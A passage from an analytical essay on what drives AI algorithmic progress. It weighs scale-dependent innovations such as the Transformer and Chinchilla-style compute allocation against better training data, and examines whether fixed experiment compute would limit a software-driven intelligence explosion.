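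As a result, the gap between the designs grows. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needs about 6.3 times the Transformer's compute (7.9 times in a revised calculation). To reach 4.4, it needs 26 times as much. The retro Transformer's slope is 0.089, close to the modern one's, and switching from AdamW to SGD also changed the slope little. Within the tested range, the steeper line came with the Transformer itself, and later refinements contributed little to it.

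Earlier evidence on slopes is mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also improve faster with scale than LSTMs in models of speech. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues found little difference in how fast several designs, including a Transformer-LSTM hybrid, improved with more training data.

In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's advantage from published results. They used their statistical model to predict the loss of a Transformer and of another design with the same number of parameters and amount of data, then converted the difference into compute. Their median estimate was a 7.2-fold gain, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is only about 20% of all the progress they measured. But the gain may grow with model size, which a single figure for models of many sizes would not show. They also saw no clear slowdown in progress after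 the Transformer's release, which is consistent with its advantage growing as companies trained larger models.

### Dividing compute between the network and its data

The other large contribution comes from a change in how developers divide compute between network size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into a larger network. Under their formula, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for a network about 29 times larger but only about 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained the Chinchilla model, concluded that both should grow equally, by about ten times each. Later work traced Kaplan's error to small experiments, parameters missing from the count, and a warm-up period at the start of training that stayed the same length in every run.

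Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this "Chinchilla rebalancing" instead of measuring it. They took Hoffmann's scaling law as correct and assumed that developers had previously followed Kaplan's formula. Their equation gives an efficiency gain of about 1.2-fold for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4-fold at 10²² and 9.4-fold at 2 × 10²³. This isn't a simple change of slope, because as runs grow, the two methods first converge, at very small sizes, and then diverge. A company that already used more text than Kaplan recommended would have gained less.

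For a run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they take as the compute frontier for 2025, they estimate that current methods are 21,400 times as efficient as an LSTM. The Transformer, with compute divided as Kaplan proposed, contributes a factor of 846, and the rebalancing contributes nearly 10. Because these factors multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms, which gives about 68% for the Transformer and 23% for the rebalancing. The remaining 9% is a factor of about 2.5, mostly from mixture-of-experts models.

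For the period up to 2023, the total is 6,930, of which scale-dependent changes account for 2,700. The original estimate of 22,000 is about 3.2 times as large as this total. Better data, better tokenization or many small innovations that the experiments left out might explain the difference.

### From 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP

Nobody has trained an LSTM near frontier scale, so these totals depend on extrapolating from small experiments. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is 6.3-fold at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so it grows 4.1-fold as compute grows 30-fold. If the advantage follows a power law, its exponent is ln(26/6.3) / ln 30, or about 0.417. Going from 10¹⁵ to 10²³ FLOP multiplies compute by 10⁸, so the advantage would be 6.3 × (10⁸)^0.417, between 13,000 and 14,000.

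The result is very sensitive to the exponent. The fitted slopes imply an exponent of 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, and the same calculation then gives about 8,000. A change of less than 0.03 in the exponent reduces the result by roughly 40%.

Anson Ho finds scale dependence plausible but calls the extrapolation heroic in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and at less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the trend has to continue for another five or six powers of ten. Even the 26-fold gap seems to depend on extrapolation, because if the Transformer reaches the loss being compared with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷, more than any LSTM in the experiments received.

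Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by raising and lowering the difference between the two slopes by 25%, while keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured. The total gain up to 2023 then ranged from 485 to 35,860, around a revised central estimate of 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total, so that finding is more secure than the size of the gain.

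Poor tuning of the LSTMs could also exaggerate the gap. Researchers long thought SGD was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that made it work nearly as well as Adam. Few people have tried to find good settings for large LSTMs. In one small LSTM, turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training, lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

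An experiment could check part of the extrapolation with fairly little compute. The fitted lines predict that an LSTM needs about 100 times the compute to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP. If a carefully tuned LSTM needed only 20 times as much, the estimates for the frontier would be far too high.

### Progress relative to what?

Scale dependence also makes the yearly rate of efficiency improvement depend on which architecture is the baseline. Suppose a company stops inventing anything and trains the same modern mixture-of-experts Transformer each year with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. The gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x. Both calculations are correct, but the 63% growth comes entirely from the added compute, not from new inventions.

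Innovations that help more at larger scale can distort some estimates of algorithmic progress more than others. The 2024 statistical estimate covers the period when researchers moved from LSTMs to Transformers, and it attributes some gains to the passage of time that may have needed larger training runs. Tracking the least compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability is less prone to this error, since using an old training method at a larger scale cannot reduce that amount.

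This limits how much scale dependence can explain. The models in Aaron Scher's 16-fold estimate date from 2023 to 2025, after both the Transformer and the Chinchilla result, so something else must account for most of the fall he measured. Ho notes in his Epoch AI post that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he thinks better data explains more easily than scale dependence does. Both causes can act together, and better data might make the line steeper.

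### Other innovations that may depend on scale

*On the Origin* might understate the scale dependence of mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so they can have many more parameters without a matching increase in computation. Gundlach and colleagues treat the benefit as a constant factor of 2, partly because the studies they reviewed were hard to compare. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two studies that fitted scaling laws to these models, and in both the gain grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

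The two studies disagree badly, since the larger gain appears at a hundredth of the compute used for the smaller one. Still, replacing the constant gain of 2 with one that grows with scale and reaches 7 would raise the total gain for 2025 from 21,400 to about 75,000, and the scale-dependent share from 91% to about 98%.

There is much less evidence on post-training. Forethought argues that reinforcement learning on checkable problems probably depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes. Small models also stop improving at a lower level of performance. But nobody has measured how the efficiency gain from this training changes with compute, and the experiment would be hard to design because the result also depends on all the earlier stages of training. Scale can even reverse a benefit. In one study Forethought cites, filtering the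 training text helped when compute was scarce, but with enough compute, not filtering worked best.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a separate attempt to sort innovations by how much compute they need. Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab compared successive models from the GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek families and noted which innovations appeared only in the largest ones. They then tested some of the innovations on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. At that size, layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to compute the Transformer's central operation) gave a combined gain of about 3.5x. Multi-query attention, which saves memory and is useful in large models, gave no gain in training.

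Josephson puts the Transformer's efficiency gain at 10 to 50 times or more at large scale. He estimates that innovations whose benefit grows with scale account for perhaps 99% of all past efficiency gains. His results broadly agree with Gundlach's, but his study is weaker evidence on scale because his team tested only one model size and relied on the literature for other sizes.

The two studies also define their categories differently. Josephson calls an innovation compute-dependent if its benefit appears only with a lot of compute. An innovation that already helps small models counts as independent, even if its benefit grows with scale. By that definition, the Transformer is a doubtful example of a compute-dependent innovation, because Gundlach's team found a sixfold gain in runs of only 10¹⁵ FLOP. The difference matters for automated research because AI researchers can discover an innovation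 with little compute if it already helps in tiny runs, although their company still needs large runs to get the full benefit. Innovations that help only in large runs also need large runs to be discovered.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments now come close to the size of a frontier run. Josephson replies that what counts as a small experiment has grown, and that one at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. Josephson concedes a good deal here, because a company could then keep finding such innovations with only the chips it has today.

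### How much progress would remain at fixed compute

The most useful figure for judging the chance of an intelligence explosion is how much software would have improved without larger training runs. According to Forethought, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, but would have improved only 155-fold if every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. It would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, which is about half as much progress on a logarithmic scale.

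However, most of that remaining half comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Without it, Gundlach's estimates imply a gain of less than a factor of 3 at that scale over the eight years, or a doubling time of more than five years. The calculation excludes better data and post-training, so it covers progress in network design and pretraining methods, not AI software as a whole.

One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict research, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Forethought concludes that if much of that fall requires ever larger runs, the limit on their size would stay effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

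A plan called *AI 2040* proposes the opposite policy of letting training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing the discovery of better algorithms. Slowing discovery would be difficult because larger runs make scale-dependent innovations easier to notice. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that someone would find it.

### Training compute as a limit on an explosion

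A software-driven explosion has to continue while training compute stays roughly fixed. Most models of the feedback loop assume that this is possible by writing

C = A × T,

where C now stands for AI capability, A for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute. Doubling A always does as much good as doubling T, so better algorithms can replace chips indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with a deliberately extreme alternative:

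C = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two quantities.

If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 takes capability from 1,000 to 10,000 under both equations. If A then rises to 1,000, capability reaches 100,000 under the first equation but stays at 10,000 under the second. Under the second equation, capability can never exceed T², so further improvements in algorithms don't help until training compute grows. Automated researchers might keep making discoveries, but these would no longer make the researchers more capable, so the feedback would stop.

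Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach's results show conclusively that the first equation is wrong. The evidence is good for small runs but not conclusive for frontier models, because so much of the result is extrapolation. The data don't support the second equation literally either, since the 155-fold gain at fixed compute shows that better algorithms can help a great deal without larger runs. The truth probably lies between the two equations, with better algorithms still useful at fixed compute, but less so than past progress suggests.

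Past progress may also understate future progress. Forethought suggests thinking of each scale of compute as opening a new pool of possible innovations. Researchers have had years to explore what works at 10¹⁸ FLOP and much less time at the scale of the largest current runs. If the newest pools hold many useful innovations, these could sustain an explosion for some time after training compute stopped growing. There is little evidence about how many they hold, and the estimates for 10¹⁸ FLOP don't provide any.

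Another reply to the compute limit, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that companies may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected to make large runs. If training compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that get the most from a small compute budget, as some university laboratories already do. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that what is scarce influences what people invent.

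US export controls limited DeepSeek's access to advanced chips, and the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. But Josephson notes that the most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3, such as its mixture-of-experts design, work best at large scale. DeepSeek used its limited budget very well, but that budget was still enormous by the standards of a few years earlier.

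GPT-2 is a better test because its performance is a fixed and modest target. Cunningham and colleagues give a 700-fold fall in training time. Even after allowing for faster chips, that is probably far larger than the 1.33-fold gain that Gundlach's team measured from several refinements to the Transformer. People have evidently found large savings that don't depend on larger runs, and some of them probably come from changes other than network design.

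## Better data compared with better algorithms

The Transformer and the Chinchilla result explain little of the progress since 2023, and better training data is the main alternative explanation. Most published estimates of algorithmic progress include every improvement that extra compute doesn't explain, so they cannot separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms.

### Millidge's case for data

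Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that a large fraction of the recent progress that forecasters credit to algorithms came from better data. His experience in the field makes him fairly confident of this, but he offers little detailed evidence and jokes that the argument is "theoretically just vibes".

Millidge's clearest example compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. He says their architecture and training setup are practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages. Qwen3's training data included vast amounts of synthetic (AI-generated) text, with mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. The comparison isn't controlled, because Qwen3 also had a larger dataset.

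Developers can improve existing data by filtering out spam and badly extracted pages, or by changing the mix so that the model sees more code and fewer advertisements. They can also generate new data. Microsoft's small Phi models, which learned partly from synthetic exercises, illustrate how much performance can improve at a fixed model size and compute budget. Millidge thinks such gains are easy to overlook because companies change data and scale together. Nobody has released a model of GPT-4's size trained on data like GPT-3's, but he expects such a model would be much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark.

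He also points to how much AI companies spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-made training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, and as far as he can tell, most of it came from large AI companies. Doctors and people with PhDs write questions and worked answers for this data. AI companies also buy training environments, simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Some are near-perfect copies of websites such as Airbnb or Amazon. This spending shows that companies expect better data to help, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves.

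Millidge compares the result to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. A model that has practised thousands of exam-like questions will do well in an exam even if it hasn't seen the exact questions. Llama 2 probably knows more than such a model about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test that knowledge. Some data progress is therefore a change in what models are good at, and efficiency gains measured on benchmarks overstate the improvement on everything else.

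### Compute that distillation leaves out

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to many possible next tokens, which carry more information than the single token that came next. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

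Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that a full account of a distilled model's compute includes training the teacher, running it to produce the outputs, and training the student. Published figures for training compute usually include only the last. Suppose training BERT took 100 units of compute and training its student, DistilBERT, took 3. DistilBERT would appear about 33 times more efficient. But the total for both models is at least 103 units, more than for BERT alone, so there is no gain.

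How much of the teacher's training compute to count depends on the question. If ten students share one teacher, each student's share of the total is about 13 units and the gain is nearly eightfold. A company that needs the teacher anyway can leave out its compute when deciding whether to train a student, but an estimate of how little compute developers would need to reach BERT's level without an existing BERT has to include it.

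Synthetic data creates the same problem when a larger model writes the training text. In his Epoch AI post, Anson Ho considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case, because several such gains combined could explain an improvement of orders of magnitude. Both techniques probably inflate estimates of catch-up more than estimates of frontier progress. A company with little compute has a strong incentive to train on a stronger rival's outputs, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The best model usually has no stronger model to learn from, although Ho thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from the larger GPT-4.5.

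### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides algorithmic progress into finer categories in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He stresses that he is not an expert on training language models and that his figures are rough.

| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Transformer, AdamW, mixture-of-experts | Large for the Transformer; otherwise probably under 10 times since 2018 |
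| Handling longer texts | Attention methods that need less memory | Very important, but no figure |
| Tuning for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20 times over a hasty first version, with a firm ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, distillation, filtering | Important, but no overall figure |
| New abilities | Training on human preferences, reasoning, images | Not really measurable as efficiency |

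Byrnes agrees with Millidge that data has driven much of the improvement, since companies would hardly spend billions on it otherwise, but he doesn't claim that it explains most of the gain in training efficiency. He treats reinforcement learning on checkable problems as a separate category, whereas Millidge calls it the main algorithmic advance of recent years, though one that depends heavily on data. Byrnes also says distillation helps lower the cost of running models, because small models distilled from the largest ones improve as those do, and then reach levels of performance that used to require a large model.

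Byrnes applies his breakdown to nanochat, the program that matches GPT-2's performance. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and matching it now costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning for the hardware and 8 from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of arithmetic operations. Together they give a factor of 40, of which data contributes about 56% on a logarithmic scale. But Byrnes chose these numbers to show that his account could fit the total, so they don't confirm it.

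A critical reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists about fifteen techniques that Gundlach and colleagues left out of their experiments, including an optimizer called Muon that may double efficiency by itself. It also compares three model families trained without distillation or synthetic data. DeepMind's 2021 Gopher reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the compute that Pythia and Cerebras-GPT needed in 2023.

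The critic takes this as evidence of algorithmic gains that published work doesn't explain. Byrnes answers that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books, and far more news. Better methods at DeepMind could also explain the gap. Either way, an older model beat two newer ones by a factor of ten, so differences between laboratories can be as large as several years of measured progress.

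### What existing estimates can and cannot separate

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate and still found progress of about 6 times a year, which suggests that distillation doesn't explain most of the measured progress. Among the models that made the best use of their compute, the gain was about 9 times a year, with a range from 3 to 40.

This is good evidence that distillation isn't the whole explanation, though companies may have distilled some of the remaining models without disclosing it. It is much weaker evidence against Millidge's argument, because those models still benefited from better filtering, better mixtures and text written by experts. A sixfold annual gain could come mostly from data even if none of it came from distillation. Ho is not yet convinced that the numbers add up.

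The 2024 statistical model by Ho and colleagues seems to offer a more direct test, but its split between parameters and data is uncertain. The model gives each a separate yearly rate of improvement. Ho reports that most of the progress appeared as better use of data, as Millidge would expect, but with very wide confidence intervals. Small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes gave parameters the larger share, while the total stayed much more stable. The split is probably unstable because larger models usually train on more text, which makes the two effects hard to tell apart.

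Even a stable split wouldn't separate better data from better algorithms, because "better use of data" means that a model learns more from each token, and either a better network or better text can cause that. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that innovations in image recognition mostly helped researchers get more from compute rather than from data. But the study used ImageNet, a benchmark that comes with its own training images, which leaves less room for better data than the open web does.

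Gundlach and colleagues accounted for most of the historical gain with almost no contribution from data. The revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, and data could account for some of it. The paper cites a comparison in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three, although the creators of DCLM, a newer dataset, claim a tenfold gain.

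However, the total that Gundlach's team set out to explain was estimated from loss. A comment titled *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data* points out that better data may affect useful tasks much more than loss. A model trained on educational pages can get better at answering questions without getting better at predicting ordinary web text. Gundlach's accounting could therefore be nearly complete for loss and still miss most of the benefit of better data.

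### Crossing old and new data with old and new algorithms

Millidge proposes an experiment to separate the effects of data and algorithms. Researchers would train four models with the same amount of compute, using a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on both 2022 data and 2025 data. If data matters more, updating only the data should improve on the all-2022 model by more than updating only the recipe. Repeating the comparison at several scales would show whether either advantage grows with the size of the training run.

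*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) reports a larger version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one public training recipe and one public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a fully open model. The datasets range from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users recommended, to UltraFineWeb, whose creators trained a classifier to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

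Patel and Han trained combinations of these recipes and datasets at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, including all 49 pairings at about 3 × 10¹⁸. For each combination, they searched for the best way to split compute between model size and amount of text. Because loss isn't a fair comparison between models trained on different datasets, they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They calculated how much less compute the newer recipe or dataset needed to match the 2019 score.

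| What changed | Efficiency gain, 2019–2025 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Dataset | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Both together | About 15, from the yearly rate | 1.57 |

The data gain is about three times as large as the recipe gain, and it accounts for about two thirds of their combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Both gains are fairly close to Byrnes's guesses of 8 and 5 for nanochat. The finding does not contradict the importance of the Transformer, because every recipe here already uses one. Similarly, searching for the best division of compute between model size and training data removes the gain from the Chinchilla result.

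Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, since adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores at one compute budget. But the improvements seem to overlap more when measured by compute. If they were independent, the combined gain would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44, instead of 15. The separate gains therefore don't clearly show how much each factor contributed to the joint improvement.

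The experiment may also overstate the importance of data relative to algorithms because its training runs were small. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took nearly 400,000 times as much compute as the largest of them. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas large ones can absorb a lot of it without much harm. Some algorithmic changes, such as those that keep training stable, matter mainly because they make long runs on many chips possible, and they may save no compute in small runs.

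*Physics of Language Models* (2026) warns that differences between carefully tuned architectures can almost disappear for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. That training takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 80 times Patel and Han's largest budget. Unequal tuning can also make differences look larger than they are. With better tuning, an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's version, which had the same data and compute. Patel and Han mainly tuned the learning rate, so they may have credited the newer recipes with gains that the older ones could have had with better tuning.

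The results also depend on the choice of benchmark. The Pile, a dataset that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText on these questions, but it might do better on a programming test. UltraFineWeb's classifier selects text that is expected to improve performance, so part of the twelvefold gain may be the Flynn effect that Millidge describes.

The experiment supports Millidge's thesis for small pretraining runs, but it is only weak evidence about frontier models. It also leaves out distillation, synthetic data, expert-written examples and training environments, which make up much of his case. Repeating it at 10²² FLOP with harder benchmarks would be a stronger test. If the gain from a better recipe overtook the gain from better data at that scale, his thesis would probably be wrong about pretraining at the frontier.

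### Filtering can run out, but environments may not

If most of the gain from better data comes from filtering, it can't continue indefinitely. Patel and Han's datasets are mostly selections from the same archive of web pages. Stricter filtering leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than training once on a larger, less strictly filtered collection.

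Automated researchers might still make this kind of progress very quickly. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, notes that researchers can often test a change to a dataset by training a model on it and measuring the result. AI systems could run many such tests without any deep new idea. This would probably lead to what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, with rapid gains until there is little left to improve in how the available text is selected.

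Unlike web text, training environments are not limited to a fixed stock. An AI system that can program can also write new tasks and the code that checks the answers. A model trained on those tasks might then build harder ones, creating a feedback loop that needs no new web text. Ho suggests that an intelligence explosion might come from better environments alone. Training compute could then limit progress less than the Transformer results imply, unless the benefit of better data also depends on scale.

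Besides a supply of tasks, this kind of training needs checking code that can recognize good work. It is easier to check whether a program runs than to judge a research idea whose value becomes clear only a year later. Training also has to improve performance on tasks outside the environments, and Millidge doubts that it does so enough. He thinks the need for so many purpose-built examples suggests that models lack a general ability to learn, and that covering every human skill this way would be slow, extremely expensive and unlikely to lead to superintelligence. Using AI to build the environments would reduce the expense, and a loop confined to AI research would need far fewer skills, but neither would make the learning more general.

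Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* disputes some people's prediction of a sudden jump once companies replace today's poor environments with good ones. A more informative test of the feedback argument would be to have AI systems build all the environments for a new model, with training compute held fixed, and then measure the model on research tasks that people had kept separate. If the model improved a lot inside the environments but only a little outside them, that would be strong evidence against an explosion from this source.

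Distillation would contribute mainly by making AI researchers cheaper to run. If the best model stopped improving, its students could approach its level but would have no better teacher to learn from. One way around this limit, which Byrnes includes among the data improvements, is to train a model to give quickly the answers it previously reached only after long reasoning. This takes compute to generate the reasoning but doesn't require a larger teacher.

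Byrnes instead takes the modest gains in core algorithms as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the best a given approach can do with the available data and hardware. That would leave automated researchers few large savings to find in today's language models. He still expects a sudden takeoff from a future kind of AI that needs little compute and doesn't depend on training data for its abilities, but concedes that the history of language models is not strong evidence about such a system.

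## Researchers' labour and compute for experiments

Better algorithms and better data both come from research, which companies pay for mainly by hiring people and buying computation for experiments. Automation would multiply the labour without adding any chips. Some writers expect progress to speed up enormously anyway, while others expect the automated researchers to spend most of their time waiting for chips. The evidence is thin, and which view it supports depends on how large a useful experiment has to be.

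### What AI companies spend on research

In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development, and only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated this from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, and from its own estimates of the cost of each final run. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The run would cost $130 million if all three values were at the low end and $1.2 billion if all were at the high end. The share is quite uncertain, but even the high figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

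The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Companies run so many trials because a large training run is expensive and its results are uncertain. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithms before it commits to a large run.

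OpenAI seems typical in this. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (or Zhipu AI), which disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
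| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. All these figures measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation performed than of the spending.

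Budgets have grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute in 2025 at $9 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

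Much of that money goes to research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. The $5.9 billion includes final training runs and the Claude models that Anthropic's staff use. Some of those models do research, so the compute they use counts as labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute any laboratory uses to run AI systems for research.

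Staff numbers have grown more slowly. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that they grew by a factor of 2 a year at OpenAI, 2.4 at Anthropic and 1.4 at DeepMind, or 1.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Anthropic using Epoch AI's counts. These figures cover all employees, so they can overstate the growth in research staff if a company hires mostly salespeople. Still, compute spending per employee has been rising at OpenAI and Anthropic, and each dollar buys more computation every year.

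### Substitutes, complements and the ceiling

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as gas heating can for electric heating. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like lorries and drivers. Researchers' labour and compute could be either. Extra researchers might design experiments so carefully that fewer are needed, or they might have to wait for the same chips as everyone else.

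Economists often describe the possibilities with one formula, which Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, applies to AI research:

F = (a·L^ρ + (1−a)·K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour, K is experiment compute and F is the pace of software progress. All three equal 1 today, so F = 10 means progress at ten times today's pace. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters at today's mix of inputs, where 1% more labour raises F by a% and 1% more compute raises it by (1−a)%. The outer exponent, 1/ρ, undoes the inner one, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace.

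The remaining symbol, ρ, determines how well labour and compute can replace each other. At ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted sum, and a company could make progress with only one input. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches L^a × K^(1−a), in which adding labour always helps, but each addition helps less than the last. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements and the scarcer one limits progress. If ρ is very negative, F is approximately the smaller of L and K.

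Suppose compute stays at today's level, so K = 1, and labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and F approaches (1−a)^(1/ρ). With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace. With ρ = −0.5, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2), or 4 times today's pace. At ρ = 0, the pace is the square root of L, so it rises without limit.

| Labour compared with today | Pace at ρ = 0 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = −0.5 |
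|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 3.97 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 4 |

The values in the three columns are almost identical when labour doubles but very different when it grows a thousandfold. This makes ρ very hard to measure, because ordinary data cover the small increases in labour at the top of the table, while an intelligence explosion would involve the larger ones further down.

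### The argument for a compute bottleneck

Machine learning researchers usually can't tell whether an idea works until they train a model with it, which takes compute. Better planning can save some experiments, but past a certain point, adding researchers doesn't help without more compute. The easy ideas also run out, so each new improvement takes more experiments than the last. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would then slow down however many AI researchers a company had.

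Researchers at Epoch AI quantified this argument using a study of American manufacturing whose result corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. They concluded that a software-driven explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson, who examines the argument in detail, calculates that this ρ would limit progress to about six times today's pace. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply limits of about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

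A sixfold speed-up would still fit a year of progress into two months. But that is the most that even unlimited labour could achieve, and progress would slow from that pace as ideas became harder to find.

Some models of the feedback loop avoid the problem by leaving experiments out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, uses "compute" to mean only the computation that runs automated researchers, and leaves experiment compute to future research.

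### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks the manufacturing figures are weak evidence about AI. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and the first row of the table shows how little we can learn from such data. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers cleverer or faster. Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because factories eventually reorganize to use abundant labour. AI systems that do research and think quickly might reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks.

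All this is a good reason to distrust the figure of six, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. The point about reorganizing also holds only if AI research can be done with much less compute per researcher, which is what the sceptics doubt.

His most important reply is that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability. Neither labour nor the number of experiments would then be fixed during an explosion, and the argument for a ceiling would lose its main premise.

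A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative, for instance those that use 1% of the compute of a frontier run. Better software doesn't let a company run more of these experiments if it also uses the software to train a more capable frontier model. Davidson replies, as he does to Josephson, that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and that progress hasn't slowed even though experiments near the frontier have become rarer worldwide.

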